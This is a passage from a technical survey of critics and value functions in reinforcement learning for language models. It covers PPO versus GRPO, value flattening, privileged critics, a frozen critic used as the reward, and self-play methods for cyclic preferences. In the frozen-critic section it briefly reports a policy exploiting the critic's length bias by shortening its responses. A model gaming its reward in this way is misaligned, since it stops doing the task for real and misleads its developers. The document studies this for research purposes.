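$$B^* = \frac{\kappa_P^2\, \nu_G - \kappa_G^2\, \nu_P}{\kappa_G^2 - \kappa_P^2} = \frac{0.64 \times 1{,}000 - 100}{1 - 0.64} = 1{,}500.$$

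The critic's advantage should last longer on longer tasks. If the final score lies between 0 and 1, the bound on the variance of the plain policy gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the score multiplies a sum that gains a random term with each step.

Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The control tasks were Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with 5, 25 or 200 actions per episode and the whole reward given at the end. The language models solved mathematics problems in a single response or worked at a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. To keep the critic's influence comparable across episode lengths, the researchers set $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the number of steps. In long episodes, the final score then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first step, which is 0.00005, 0.14 or 0.51 for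 the three settings in the table. The table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO matches or outperforms PPO.

| Task | Steps | Heavy bootstrapping ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Lighter ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Lightest ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | Leads from 256 | Leads from 1,024 | Leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | Leads from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
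| HalfCheetah | 5 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | Leads from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |
| Mathematics | up to 4,096 tokens | Leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal | up to 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

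The pattern mostly fits the theory, with one clear exception: on HalfCheetah, GRPO needs a smaller batch to match heavy bootstrapping when there are 200 steps than to beat it when there are 25. Wei and colleagues also measured the gradients directly in the control tasks. Between 5 and 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's. Its noise scale was lower at 66 of 90 checkpoints, but at the other 24 the critic made the estimate worse on both measures.

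In the control tasks, the critic seems to help mostly as a baseline. PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with the lightest bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic can still improve on a group mean because its value changes during the episode. If a response to a mathematics problem contains a fatal error, an accurate critic's value falls to 0 at the error, so the tokens after it get an advantage of 0 rather than the $-0.5$ they would get with a group mean of 0.5.

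Whether a learned value function saves computation depends on the size of the training budget. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO and used 18 to 29% less computation. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

### Critics that stay flat

A critic whose value estimate hardly changes during a response offers little more than a group mean does. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that this is common in language models and called it value flattening. They stopped responses to mathematics problems at intermediate points, sampled at least 128 continuations from each point, and used the share that ended in a correct answer as the reference value. This share often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's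 estimate barely moved and sometimes changed in the opposite direction.

They trace part of the problem to the training target. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic has to predict the same final result $R$ at all $T$ positions of a response. If $v_t$ is its prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average, the loss divides into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

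The last part penalises any variation within the response. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for a response that turns out to be correct. The loss is 0.25, of which 0.06 comes from the variation, so predicting 0.57 throughout would give a lower loss. In principle, the true values still minimise the loss over unlimited responses, with a separate entry for each state. But a network trained on one continuation per state can fall short of that minimum, and updates from neighbouring states, which differ by one token, move its parameters in nearly the same direction.

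The proposed remedy, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with an extra point near the end of long ones. Averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with standard PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over PPO was only 2 points. Applying the loss at three random positions also removes most of the variance penalty, but the smaller model then scored 36.6%, below standard PPO. The penalty therefore can't fully explain SP³O's gain, and the placement of the positions matters in a way the theory doesn't capture.

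The finding raises a doubt about TCRM, which trains every position toward the same final score and also pulls neighbouring outputs together. TCRM's accuracy halfway through a response doesn't resolve this doubt, because it is measured by comparing two different responses, and Li and colleagues found that PPO's critics can tell good responses from bad while missing changes within each one. The evidence that TCRM's scores do change within a response consists of examples, such as a sharp drop when a list of Fibonacci numbers contains 10 where 8 belongs.

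### Critics with information the policy lacks

Predicting the outcome of a half-finished response can be nearly as hard as completing it. But a critic is needed only during training, so it can use information the policy will never have, such as the correct answer. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a privileged value function.

Giving the critic extra information leaves the average gradient unchanged at $\lambda = 1$ if, conditional on the text so far, that information is independent of the token being judged. A reference solution meets this condition, as do the other responses in the group and their scores. The rest of the same response does not, and a critic with access to it could predict the score exactly, which would make every advantage zero.

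In tests with 4-billion-parameter models, privileged critics, which receive extra information, beat ordinary critics on all four tasks and beat the group mean wherever there was a group. The gain over an ordinary critic was largest for Sudoku, where the privileged critic received the solved grid and the ordinary one did worse than the group mean. In a task about predicting what programs do, the privileged critic's only extra information was the three other responses in the group and their scores. It still beat the group mean, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the mean. Each result is based on two or three runs.

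A cheaper method, Tether, mixes the two baselines:

$$b_t = (1-\rho) \times \text{mean score of the other responses} + \rho\, V(s_t).$$

Training starts with $\rho = 0$ and then uses the value of $\rho$ that best predicted the scores in earlier batches. If the algorithm chose $\rho$ from the current batch, the baseline would depend on the response it is used to evaluate. Tether beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its tests. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one, and did worse on Sudoku.

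### A frozen critic as the reward

An accurate critic predicts the result before anyone checks it, so it could also replace the checker. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic during ordinary PPO on mathematics, using about 560,000 responses with checked answers. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy, using the critic's value at the last token as the reward.

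The policy easily exploited the value when it was used directly as the reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower values, and within 100 steps the policy had shortened its responses by 73%. With a correction for length, the policy rose to 29.2% on a set of competition problems, against a peak of 25.0% for PPO with a checker, but then declined as it exploited the remaining bias. The final method, Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), gives a reward of 1 if the length-corrected value exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the value past the threshold does not increase the reward. The method fits the correction and the threshold to 512 responses with known outcomes.

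RFPO trained stably and averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a checker. But both started from a policy that scored 40.0%, so this phase of training added little in either case. The clearer benefits are that each step took 28% less time and that the critic could score responses cut off by the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses were unfinished, yet RFPO did slightly better in validation than PPO under the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost none finished, and the policy's validation score fell from 49.1% to 39.1% even as its success rate in training rose from 5.5% to 19.3%.

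A critic's overall accuracy can hide this weakness. After 256 tokens, this critic separated eventual successes from failures almost perfectly across all problems, mostly because it had learned which problems were hard. At that point, its ranking of attempts at the same problem was close to chance.

### From checked answers to preferences

Only two of these studies trained their policies on preferences, and neither tested standard bootstrapping with GAE.

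| Study | Source of the final score | Use of the critic in training the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Preferences | Baseline |
| Huang and colleagues | Preferences or ratings | Supplies the advantage itself |
| Wei and colleagues | Checked answers, hidden tests, control scores | Baseline and bootstrapping |
| Li and colleagues, on value flattening | Checked answers | Baseline |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Checked answers | Baseline in the main tests |
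| Li and colleagues, on a frozen critic | A critic fitted to checked answers | Reward and baseline |

The formula for GAE and the account of alignment and noise do not depend on where the score comes from. A score learned from preferences makes the critic's task harder in one respect, because the critic has to learn each prompt's arbitrary zero point unless it starts from TCRM, which already contains it. Subtracting a group mean removes the zero point without having to learn it. If the critic's error in the zero point is the same at every token, it adds only noise.

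Other results depend on information that preferences don't provide. The critics in the comparison of PPO and GRPO all received privileged information, which was a solution for mathematics, the hidden tests for terminal tasks, and the reward accumulated so far for control tasks. A judge of whole trajectories does not provide that running reward, so PPO's lead at small batch sizes may be smaller when the score comes from preferences. The version of the privileged critic that uses only the other responses in a group and their learned scores should still work, because both remain available. RFPO's threshold would not transfer directly, since comparisons of responses to the same prompt don't determine what score is good enough. A developer could instead give a reward of 1 for beating a reference response to that prompt.

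With a reward fitted to preferences, a more accurate critic also helps the policy exploit the reward's errors, as any stronger optimiser does.

For short responses, a critic may not be worth the extra computation. Nikulkov's PPO runs used 256 responses per update, none longer than 1,024 tokens. In the mathematics experiments of Wei and colleagues, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, GRPO already matched lightly bootstrapped PPO at that batch size. A critic is more likely to be worthwhile when a judge compares whole episodes of a long task, such as an hour of work at a terminal, because each episode takes a lot of time and computation to produce and one preference is the only feedback on thousands of actions.

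## Cyclic preferences and the value functions defined for them

Every critic in the previous section predicts a score, and scores rank trajectories from worst to best. Cyclic preferences allow no such ranking, because a judge prefers one trajectory to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. An agent can still learn a value function for these preferences, but the function has to measure how well a policy does against a particular opponent, usually the policy itself.

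### Two ways to produce a cycle

Suppose a two-legged robot can walk in three ways, and the table ranks each gait on three qualities.

| Gait | Height | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Fast | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Stable | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If a judge prefers whichever gait is better on two of the three qualities, the judge's preferences form a cycle. The judge prefers High to Fast for its height and stability, Fast to Stable for its height and speed, and Stable to High for its speed and stability. Colaço Carr and colleagues credit Kenneth May with the observation, published in 1954, that judgements based on several features can be cyclic.

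The columns can also represent three people instead of three qualities. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer High to Fast, two prefer Fast to Stable, and two prefer Stable to High. This is Condorcet's paradox, and Munos and colleagues give an equivalent example. A randomly drawn person agrees with any given preference in the cycle with probability two thirds. Randomness in the environment can also create a cycle between policies, even when the judge never errs, as in the example by Xu and colleagues.

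No reward fits such a cycle, because High would need a higher reward than Fast, Fast a higher one than Stable, and Stable a higher one than High. A preference margin $M$ is a difference in reward only if margins add up along a chain:

$$M(z, z'') = M(z, z') + M(z', z'').$$

The margin is the preference probability minus one half. With three voters, High leads Fast by $\tfrac16$ and Fast leads Stable by $\tfrac16$. If margins added, High would lead Stable by $\tfrac13$, but it trails by $\tfrac16$.

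### The policy that no other policy beats

Since every gait loses to another, the usual goal is a policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} W(\pi, \pi').$$

Preferences between policies define a game in which two players each choose a policy and a judge picks the winner. The players have the same options and their win rates add up to one, so neither can guarantee a win rate above one half. If they can mix policies at random, the minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. When both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this policy the minimax winner, a term from social choice theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name von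 Neumann winner.

For three outcomes in a cycle, the equilibrium has a simple formula. Let High lead Fast by $\alpha$, Fast lead Stable by $\beta$ and Stable lead High by $\gamma$. Against a policy that picks them with probabilities $p_H$, $p_F$ and $p_S$, each outcome's average margin must be zero, since otherwise some outcome would beat the policy:

$$\alpha p_F - \gamma p_S = 0, \qquad \beta p_S - \alpha p_H = 0, \qquad \gamma p_H - \beta p_F = 0.$$

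The solution is $p_H : p_F : p_S = \beta : \gamma : \alpha$, so each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. When the three margins are equal, each outcome has probability one third.

The equilibrium changes smoothly with the population, but the best policy for a fitted reward can change abruptly. Suppose 34% of people share the ranking in the height column and 33% share each of the others. High then has the best average record, so a Bradley-Terry reward fitted with equal weight on every pair ranks it first. A policy trained on that reward always picks High. If one percentage point of the population moves from the first group to the group that ranks Fast first, the policy always picks Fast instead. The equilibrium only changes from 34% High, 32% Fast and 34% Stable to 34% High, 34% Fast and 32% Stable. Munos and colleagues make the same argument with a similar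 population.

The equilibrium guarantee makes the even mixture better than always picking High only in the worst case. Both win half of their comparisons with the mixture, but always picking High loses two thirds of its comparisons to always picking Stable. The worst case would matter in poker, but an agent that serves users has no opponent trying to exploit it.

Swamy and colleagues give a better reason to mix, which is that it avoids leaving a large group consistently unhappy. If the agent always picks High, the person with the speed ranking always gets their last choice, while under the mixture everyone gets their first choice a third of the time. An agent that knows whom it is serving can give each person their first choice every time, so a cycle that comes only from voting disappears.

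Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that an average win rate hides how the wins are distributed. A response that half the population always prefers and the other half always rejects has the same average as one that everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They prove that, with a penalty for drift, the resulting game still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy.

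### Learning by playing against oneself

A preference margin averaged over the outcomes of two policies is what decision theorists call a skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It changes sign when the policies are swapped, and it is linear in each policy's outcome probabilities. In 2016, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues combined these utilities with Q-learning in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, so their method keeps a Q-function. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, the method compares only the states in which episodes end, and it has a convergence guarantee but no experiments with function approximation.

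Munos and colleagues treat a language model's whole response as one action and do not learn a value function. They first train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, then improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model:

$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\lambda}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\lambda}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, \rho(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}.$$

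Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drift, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\rho(y \succ \bar\pi_t)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response from the mixture. In the policy gradient version, the return is the preference probability minus one half. The one half is a baseline that does not have to be learned, because any policy wins half its comparisons with itself.

The best version on a summarisation task, as judged by Google's PaLM 2, gave the reference model a weight of 12.5% in the mixture. It beat pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and an RLHF baseline in 60%. Munos and colleagues do not claim this proves their approach is better, because the two approaches used different learned models. The preference model predicted people's choices with a peak accuracy of about 78%, compared with 76% for the reward model.

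Swamy and colleagues apply self-play to whole trajectories. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works as follows:

1. Run the current policy to get a trajectory.
2. Compare it with each trajectory in a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones.
3. Use its average result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, as its return, and divide this equally among its steps.
4. Pass the steps and their rewards to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or soft actor-critic.

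SPO therefore has a value function if the chosen algorithm has one. Dividing the return equally among the steps does not change which policies are best, but it makes the critic harder to train. A step's reward now depends on the rest of the trajectory, so the same state and action can earn different rewards in different episodes. Swamy and colleagues still found that the division sped up learning considerably.

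In a test with three options and three groups of voters, SPO nearly matched the exact equilibrium across a range of group sizes. A policy trained on a fitted reward typically converged to a single option. But when the judge gave random wrong answers about ordinary tasks, training on a fitted reward did noticeably better than SPO in some environments, because the reward model averages out errors.

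### A value function with two policies

Conversations have several turns, and the agent does not control the other person's replies. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore keep a value function. Their judge compares two finished conversations that began with the same prompt, and their Q-function depends on two policies:

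$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\rho(s_{\text{end}} \succ \pi') - \lambda \sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}_k \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big].$$

The first term is the probability that the finished conversation beats one generated by $\pi'$, and $\mathrm{KL}_k$ is the policy's divergence from the reference model at turn $k$. Policy $\pi$ continues from the current state, but $\pi'$ starts from the beginning, so the finished conversation is also compared with conversations that never pass through this state.

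Suppose that in a cyclic version of the two-step example, Ac leads to High, Ad to Fast, and both trajectories through B to Stable, with each preference in the cycle holding two thirds of the time. The uniform policy ends in High a quarter of the time, Fast a quarter and Stable half. Against itself and without a penalty, its Q-values after A are 0.46 for c and 0.54 for d. Action d is better here because Fast usually beats Stable, which the opponent reaches half the time, always through B. If the opponent always chose Fast, c would have a Q-value of 0.67 and d only 0.50, so which action is better depends on the opponent's policy.

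The algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), raises the probability of actions with high Q-values while keeping the policy close to both the previous policy and the reference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\lambda\eta}\, \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\lambda\eta}\, e^{\eta\, Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,a)}.$$

MTPO converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game when each state has its own table entry and the Q-values are exact. For language models, Shani and colleagues train a policy and a critic that gives one value per turn, and they estimate advantages with GAE.

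In one task, models learned to teach a simulated student, and Gemini Ultra compared the lessons. It preferred lessons from a variant of MTPO that plays against a mixture, as Nash-MD does, to those from multi-turn RLHF 86% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models and 71% of the time with 770-million-parameter models. These gains do not show that Gemini's preferences were cyclic, because MTPO also did better than RLHF in a task where preferences contained no cycles. In that task, selling a car for the highest price, preferences followed a Bradley-Terry model of the price. When both methods learned from stored preference data, MTPO earned an average reward of 58.6 and RLHF earned 53.2. RLHF may have done worse because its reward was fitted to conversations from the starting policy, which became less relevant as training went on.

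### Markov decision contests

All these methods compare outcomes after a fixed number of steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues study agents that may act indefinitely, in a model they call the Markov decision contest. It replaces the reward in a Markov decision process with a preference margin between state-action pairs, $M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big)$.

Let $f_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of steps, over the long run, on which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Policy $\pi$ is optimal if its average margin over every other policy $\pi'$ is at least zero:

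$$\bar M(\pi,\pi') = \sum_{s,a} \sum_{s',a'} f_\pi(s,a)\, f_{\pi'}(s',a')\, M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big) \ge 0.$$

This amounts to drawing one random step from each policy's behaviour and comparing the two. If the margin is a difference in reward, the optimal policies are those with the highest average reward per step.

To learn such a policy, the agent needs a number for each step. Colaço Carr and colleagues use the step's average margin over the policy's own behaviour:

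$$c_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} f_\pi(s',a')\, M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big).$$

This number acts as a reward, but it changes whenever the policy does. Its average under the policy is always zero, because a policy has no margin over itself. The marginal value function adds it up over all future steps, and the corresponding Q-function fixes the first action:

$$V_M^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_\pi(s_t,a_t) \mid s_0 = s\big],$$

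$$Q_M^\pi(s,a) = c_\pi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_M^\pi(s').$$

The second line is a Bellman equation, so TD methods apply. The sum stays finite without a discount factor because the expected terms shrink as the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. The marginal value of a state therefore measures how much the agent gains or loses by starting there instead of at a typical point in its behaviour.

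In the walking example, let the margin be $+1$ for the better gait and $-1$ for the worse one, and suppose the robot currently spends half its time in High and a quarter each in Fast and Stable. High's reward is then $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$, Fast's is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac14$, and Stable's is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = +\tfrac14$.

At each step, the robot keeps its gait with probability one half, switches to the gait it chooses with probability one quarter, and otherwise stumbles into a random gait. Whatever its present gait, it chooses High with probability two thirds and Fast and Stable with probability one sixth each. Once the robot leaves its present gait, its expected future reward is zero, so the marginal value is the present reward times $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \cdots = 2$. This marginal value is $+\tfrac12$ for Stable, 0 for High and $-\tfrac12$ for Fast. The Bellman equation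 gives the same value for Stable: $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. From High, the Q-value is $+\tfrac18$ for choosing Stable and $-\tfrac18$ for choosing Fast.

### What the theory guarantees

The first theorem establishes that some policy that depends only on the present state is optimal, even against opponents that remember their entire history. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the environment is unichain. An environment is unichain if, under any fixed rule assigning one action to each state, the agent ends up in the same set of states, which it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. The optimal policy may have to choose actions at random, as in the walking example, whereas a Markov decision process with a reward always has a deterministic optimal policy.

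The second theorem shows that under the same assumption, an algorithm can find an exact solution in time polynomial in the number of state-action pairs. The standard method would list every deterministic policy, of which there are 59,049 with ten states and three actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead treat the frequencies $f_\pi(s,a)$ as the unknowns. Any set of frequencies is achievable if they add up to one and the agent enters each state as often as it occupies it. These conditions are linear. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the resulting linear program has $|S||A| + |S| + 1$ variables and $2|S||A| + |S| + 1$ constraints, or 41 variables and 71 constraints in this example.

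### Hedged Policy Iteration

Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) finds an approximate solution when the linear program is too large. In the tabular version, the agent starts with the uniform policy and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's frequencies $f_{\pi_k}$ and add them to a running average $\bar f$.
2. Compute the marginal Q-function $Q_M^{\pi_k}$.
3. Update every state by $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, Q_M^{\pi_k}(s,a)}$.

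After $K$ rounds, HPI returns the policy $\bar f(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \bar f(s,a')$, whose long-run frequencies equal the average of the frequencies from all rounds. In the walking example with $\eta = 1$, the first update from the policy above raises the probability of choosing Stable from 16.7% to 18.8% and lowers the probability of choosing Fast to 14.7%.

The error is the largest average margin that any opponent has over the returned policy. With a suitable learning rate and $K \ge \ln |A|$, it is at most

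$$4\, M_{\max}\, \tau\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln |A|}{K}},$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the largest possible margin and $\tau$ reflects how slowly policies settle into their long-run behaviour. This theorem adds the assumption that the environment is aperiodic, which excludes fixed rhythms such as visiting a state only on even steps. With three actions, $M_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, an error of 0.1 takes about 7,000 rounds, and halving the error takes four times as many. The number of states does not appear in the bound, but $\tau$ may grow with it.

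For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the third step becomes a policy gradient problem:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{s,a} f_{\pi_k}(s,a)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} \left[ Q_M^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \frac1\eta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} \right].$$

The logarithm penalises large changes to the policy. To form the final policy, the agent maximises $\sum_{s,a} \bar f(s,a) \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so it imitates its own past behaviour. If the agent solves both problems exactly, the convergence guarantee still holds. A variant called HPI-Clip replaces the penalty with PPO's clip and reduces to PPO when the margin is a difference in reward. With neural networks, both versions estimate frequencies and Q-values from samples, so the guarantee no longer applies directly. The experiments also estimated advantages with a discount factor of 0.99, although the theory does not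 use discounting.

### The 13 control tasks

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared HPI with SPO, which they call SPPO, on 13 simulated control tasks with episodes of up to 2,048 steps. They ran each algorithm ten times per task and measured the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final performance. They report that HPI's confidence interval "either exceeds or overlaps with" SPO's in 12 of 13 tasks. That count includes ties, which the table lists separately from wins, where the intervals do not overlap.

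| Method | Better than SPO | Intervals overlap | Worse than SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Only two of the 13 tasks have cyclic preferences. In one, the walking robot's gaits beat each other in the same order as High, Fast and Stable. In the other, a robot arm should trace a circle, because each position loses to those just ahead of it. Both versions of HPI clearly beat SPO on these two tasks. The error on them is an estimate, because the researchers had to measure it by training an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses, and a poor opponent would make any policy look good. But plots of the robots' behaviour support the result. As the estimated error fell, the arm traced a larger circle and the walker divided its time more evenly among the gaits.

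The other 11 are standard tasks in which the margin is the difference in the task's own reward. In these tasks, HPI learns from the true reward of each step minus the policy's average reward, while SPO spreads one result over the whole trajectory. HPI's lead on them therefore mostly shows the benefit of feedback at each step, which earlier sections also found without cyclic preferences. Averaging HPI-Clip's signal over longer stretches gradually turned it into SPO and lowered performance in most environments, which supports this interpretation.

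Feedback at each step also requires the judge to compare single moments from different situations. In another test, the algorithms learned preference models from 100,000 simulated comparisons, and both versions of HPI still beat SPO on both cyclic tasks and on most of the others. But a margin between moments cannot express every preference. For example, the optimal walker keeps changing gait, and someone who watches the whole walk might prefer any steady gait to that. The model can represent this preference only if the state includes the robot's recent gaits.

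### How common cycles are

The case for these methods depends partly on how often real preferences are cyclic, and none of these studies measures that. Swamy and colleagues say cycles often occur when researchers combine people's judgements, but they cite older work in psychology and economics and build the cycles in their own experiments by hand. Munos and colleagues describe cycles within one person's preferences as a long-standing research question. Umer and colleagues' preference model can represent cycles, but their ablations do not show whether this improved the results.

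If three voters rank three options independently and at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Shared tastes usually make cycles rarer, while a larger set of options contains more triples that could form one.

Counting cycles in a dataset would overstate how common they are. Suppose three responses are equally good and researchers decide each pair by a separate small vote. Two of the eight equally likely patterns of winners are cycles, so a quarter of such triples look cyclic by chance. Measuring cycles convincingly would require many judgments of all three pairs in each triple, but most preference datasets compare each prompt's responses only once or a few times.

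Even when preferences have no cycles, a preference model can be more accurate than a reward if a Bradley-Terry model does not fit them. This benefit does not require a policy that mixes several outcomes.

### Whether averaging policies is practical

When preferences are cyclic, the policy in simple self-play does not converge. If the walker overuses High, the update favours Stable, then Fast, then High again. With a fixed learning rate, the policy circles the even mixture and drifts away from it, and only the average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee for this average, but in practice they return the single policy that does best in validation. In their experiment with a four-legged robot and circular preferences, successive policies ended their episodes in different places, so the robot covered the circle only over the course of training,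 and any one of those policies could be easy to beat.

The agent could store every policy and pick one at random for each episode, but Munos and colleagues point out that this takes too much memory for language models. They tried averaging the policies' parameters, which gives no guarantee because a network's behaviour is not linear in its parameters. The two averaged policies won 40% and 45% of comparisons with the best Nash-MD version.

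HPI's imitation step needs only stored behaviour. On the cyclic tasks, the agent imitated about 490 past trajectories, roughly one per round, which takes little compute for a policy network with two layers of 64 units. The researchers skipped this step on the other 11 tasks. A language model could imitate a sample of its earlier responses in the same way, but Colaço Carr and colleagues tested HPI only on simulated robots.

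Nash-MD and MTPO avoid averaging because the penalty for drift makes the latest policy converge. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a similar result for policies with parameters instead of a table, and adds a stabilising step after finding that plain self-play may be unstable. The cost is that these methods converge to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which satisfies

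$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\rho(y \succ \pi^*)/\lambda}.$$

In the three-voter cycle, win rates differ by at most one third, so with $\lambda = 1$ training can change the reference model's odds between any two gaits by a factor of at most 1.4. If the reference model almost always picks High, the trained model will too. A smaller penalty brings the policy closer to the true equilibrium but weakens the convergence guarantee. For Nash-MD, the divergence from the penalised equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\lambda^2(T+1))$. With $\lambda = 0.008$, the value used in the summarisation experiments, this bound stays above 1 for the first 125,000 updates.
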